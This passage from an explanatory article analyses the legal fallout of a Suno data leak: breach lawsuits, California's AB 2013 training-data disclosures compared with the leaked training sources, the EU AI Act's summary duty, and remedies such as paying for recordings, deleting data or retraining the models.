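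The customers' main difficulty will be showing harm. Federal courts hear only cases about a real injury, and one of the complaints relies heavily on the risk of future fraud. In 2023, the appeals court that covers Massachusetts let a similar suit against a pharmacy proceed, because thieves had deliberately taken the data and someone had apparently used one victim's details to file a false tax return. That breach included Social Security numbers. The Suno customers' data was also stolen deliberately, but it was less sensitive, and there are no public reports of fraud using it.

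Credit monitoring is an odd remedy for this breach. It alerts people when someone applies for a loan in their name, which is hard to do with only an email address and the last four digits of a card. It would help little against fraudulent messages, which are the more likely danger. No ruling in either case has surfaced.

State attorneys general could act without a class action. NAAG's *Data Breaches* lists Uber among the companies that have settled with groups of states. Uber paid $148 million after hiding a 2016 breach of 57 million accounts for a year. Suno's breach involved a similar number of accounts, but Uber's hackers also got about 600,000 driver's licence numbers, which state laws clearly cover. More recently, attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and stop the testing that had led to a security breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney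 General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They are not known to have sent Suno a similar letter.

### California's training-data law

Suno responded to the leak partly by pointing to its disclosure under California's AB 2013 law, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and offered to Californians, whether free or paid. Under the California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency* (2024), a developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its website. The law's sponsor, Jacqui Irwin, wanted to help consumers judge whether to trust an AI system, according to Perkins Coie's *AB 2013*.

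The summary has to cover twelve points, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of items, whether any are under copyright, whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets, and when it collected the data. Tene's *California's AB 2013* interprets "data" broadly enough to include whole copyrighted works. But the law does not require a list of songs, nor does it expressly require web addresses, so a developer can describe its sources in very general terms.

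The table compares Suno's filing for its music models, as it stood in December 2026, with the published details of the leak.

| Point in the law | Suno's filing | Leaked code |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Users' content and activity, unnamed licensing partners, and some public instrument samples | YouTube Music, Deezer, Genius, Pond5 and others |
| Amount | Over 100 million audio files | 381,813 hours in nine datasets |
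| Copyright | Some material "may be subject to" protection | Sources that host large amounts of copyrighted music |
| Collection dates | Since 2023, still continuing | Apparently 2023 and 2024 |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Nothing published |

The filing may be accurate. Suno retired its older models in September, and the December text may describe only the training data for their replacement, v6. The filing's 2023 start date would still make sense, because Suno has had users' songs to train on since that year. The July version may also have been different. Suno's spokesperson cited its "filings and disclosures" when saying that the company had trained on public files from other websites, which is hard to reconcile with the December text.

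If Suno did rewrite the filing, Californians can no longer learn from it how the company built the models they used for most of 2026. The law requires developers to document a system when they release or substantially change it, but does not clearly require them to keep old documentation online.

In the filing, Suno says it trains on user content and synthetic data, and that the amount available matches the number of songs its service has generated. This suggests that Suno trains on its models' own songs, as Universal and Sony allege in their dispute over v6. It does not establish that those songs came from models trained on the labels' recordings.

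Suno's vague wording on copyright is common. Anthropic also stated that its training data may include copyrighted material, according to *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*. The same article says several large developers had published nothing by early 2026. It also says Elon Musk's xAI sued California to block the law two days before it took effect. xAI argues that the law would force it to give away trade secrets. Suno made a similar argument when it asked a judge to seal the size of its training set.

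AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. California's attorney general could probably enforce it through the state's law on unfair business practices, which allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation. No such action against Suno is known.

### Does the EU's training summary apply to Suno?

The EU's AI Act would require more detail, if it applies. Providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. For scraped material, they must list the largest 10 percent of website domains by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. About 70 percent of the audio in the leaked datasets came from YouTube, so it would almost certainly have appeared in a summary of that collection. Deezer, at 3 percent, might have been left out if Suno had scraped many other sites.

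Suno may not have to fill in the form, because its models may not count as general-purpose. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and Suno's models mainly make songs. Under the European Commission's guidance, the ability to generate language, including spoken language, is a sign that a large model is general-purpose, and Suno's models do sing words. But the guidance also excludes models that are good only at a narrow task, which seems to fit Suno's models better.

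Even if the duty applies, models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Suno released v6 after the 2025 cutoff, so that model would have no grace period. Suno told the Munich court that it complied with the AI Act, but this does not show that it considers its models general-purpose, because the Act has other rules for AI-generated audio. Suno is not known to have published a European summary.

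Before the leak, US Senator Peter Welch had proposed the TRAIN Act, which would let copyright owners subpoena a company's training records if they believe in good faith that it trained on their work. Those records would be much more useful to an independent musician than either summary, because they could show whether Suno had copied a particular song.

### What would the demands require of Suno?

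If Suno paid for every recording at the €289 a track that Jamendo tried to charge Nvidia, 10 million recordings would cost €2.89 billion, many times what Suno earns in a year. Suno's agreements with music companies instead give them a share of its revenue, so its payments grow only when its revenue does.

Disclosure would take much less work, because the labels have already used fingerprinting to identify the titles and artists of millions of Suno's files. But publishing a list of them would invite many more lawsuits.

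Deletion could cover only the audio files or also the models trained on them. Suno could erase the files once the courts no longer need them as evidence, but this would not change the models. Developers have no reliable way to remove one recording's influence from a finished model, so they would normally have to train a new one without it. American copyright law lets a judge order the destruction of illegal copies and of articles used to reproduce them, though it is unsettled whether an AI model counts as either. In privacy cases, the US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models built on improperly obtained data. In 2021, it applied this remedy to Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition.

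Suno has shown that it can replace its models. Its product chief, Jack Brody, told Music Business Worldwide that many of the things that make a model better are "actually not the data it is trained on". If so, retraining without Universal's and Sony's recordings would reduce the quality of Suno's models less than one might expect. But if v6 learned from songs that the old models made, a court that wanted to remove the influence of the labels' recordings completely would have to exclude those songs too, and Suno would lose much of the material it now says it trains on.
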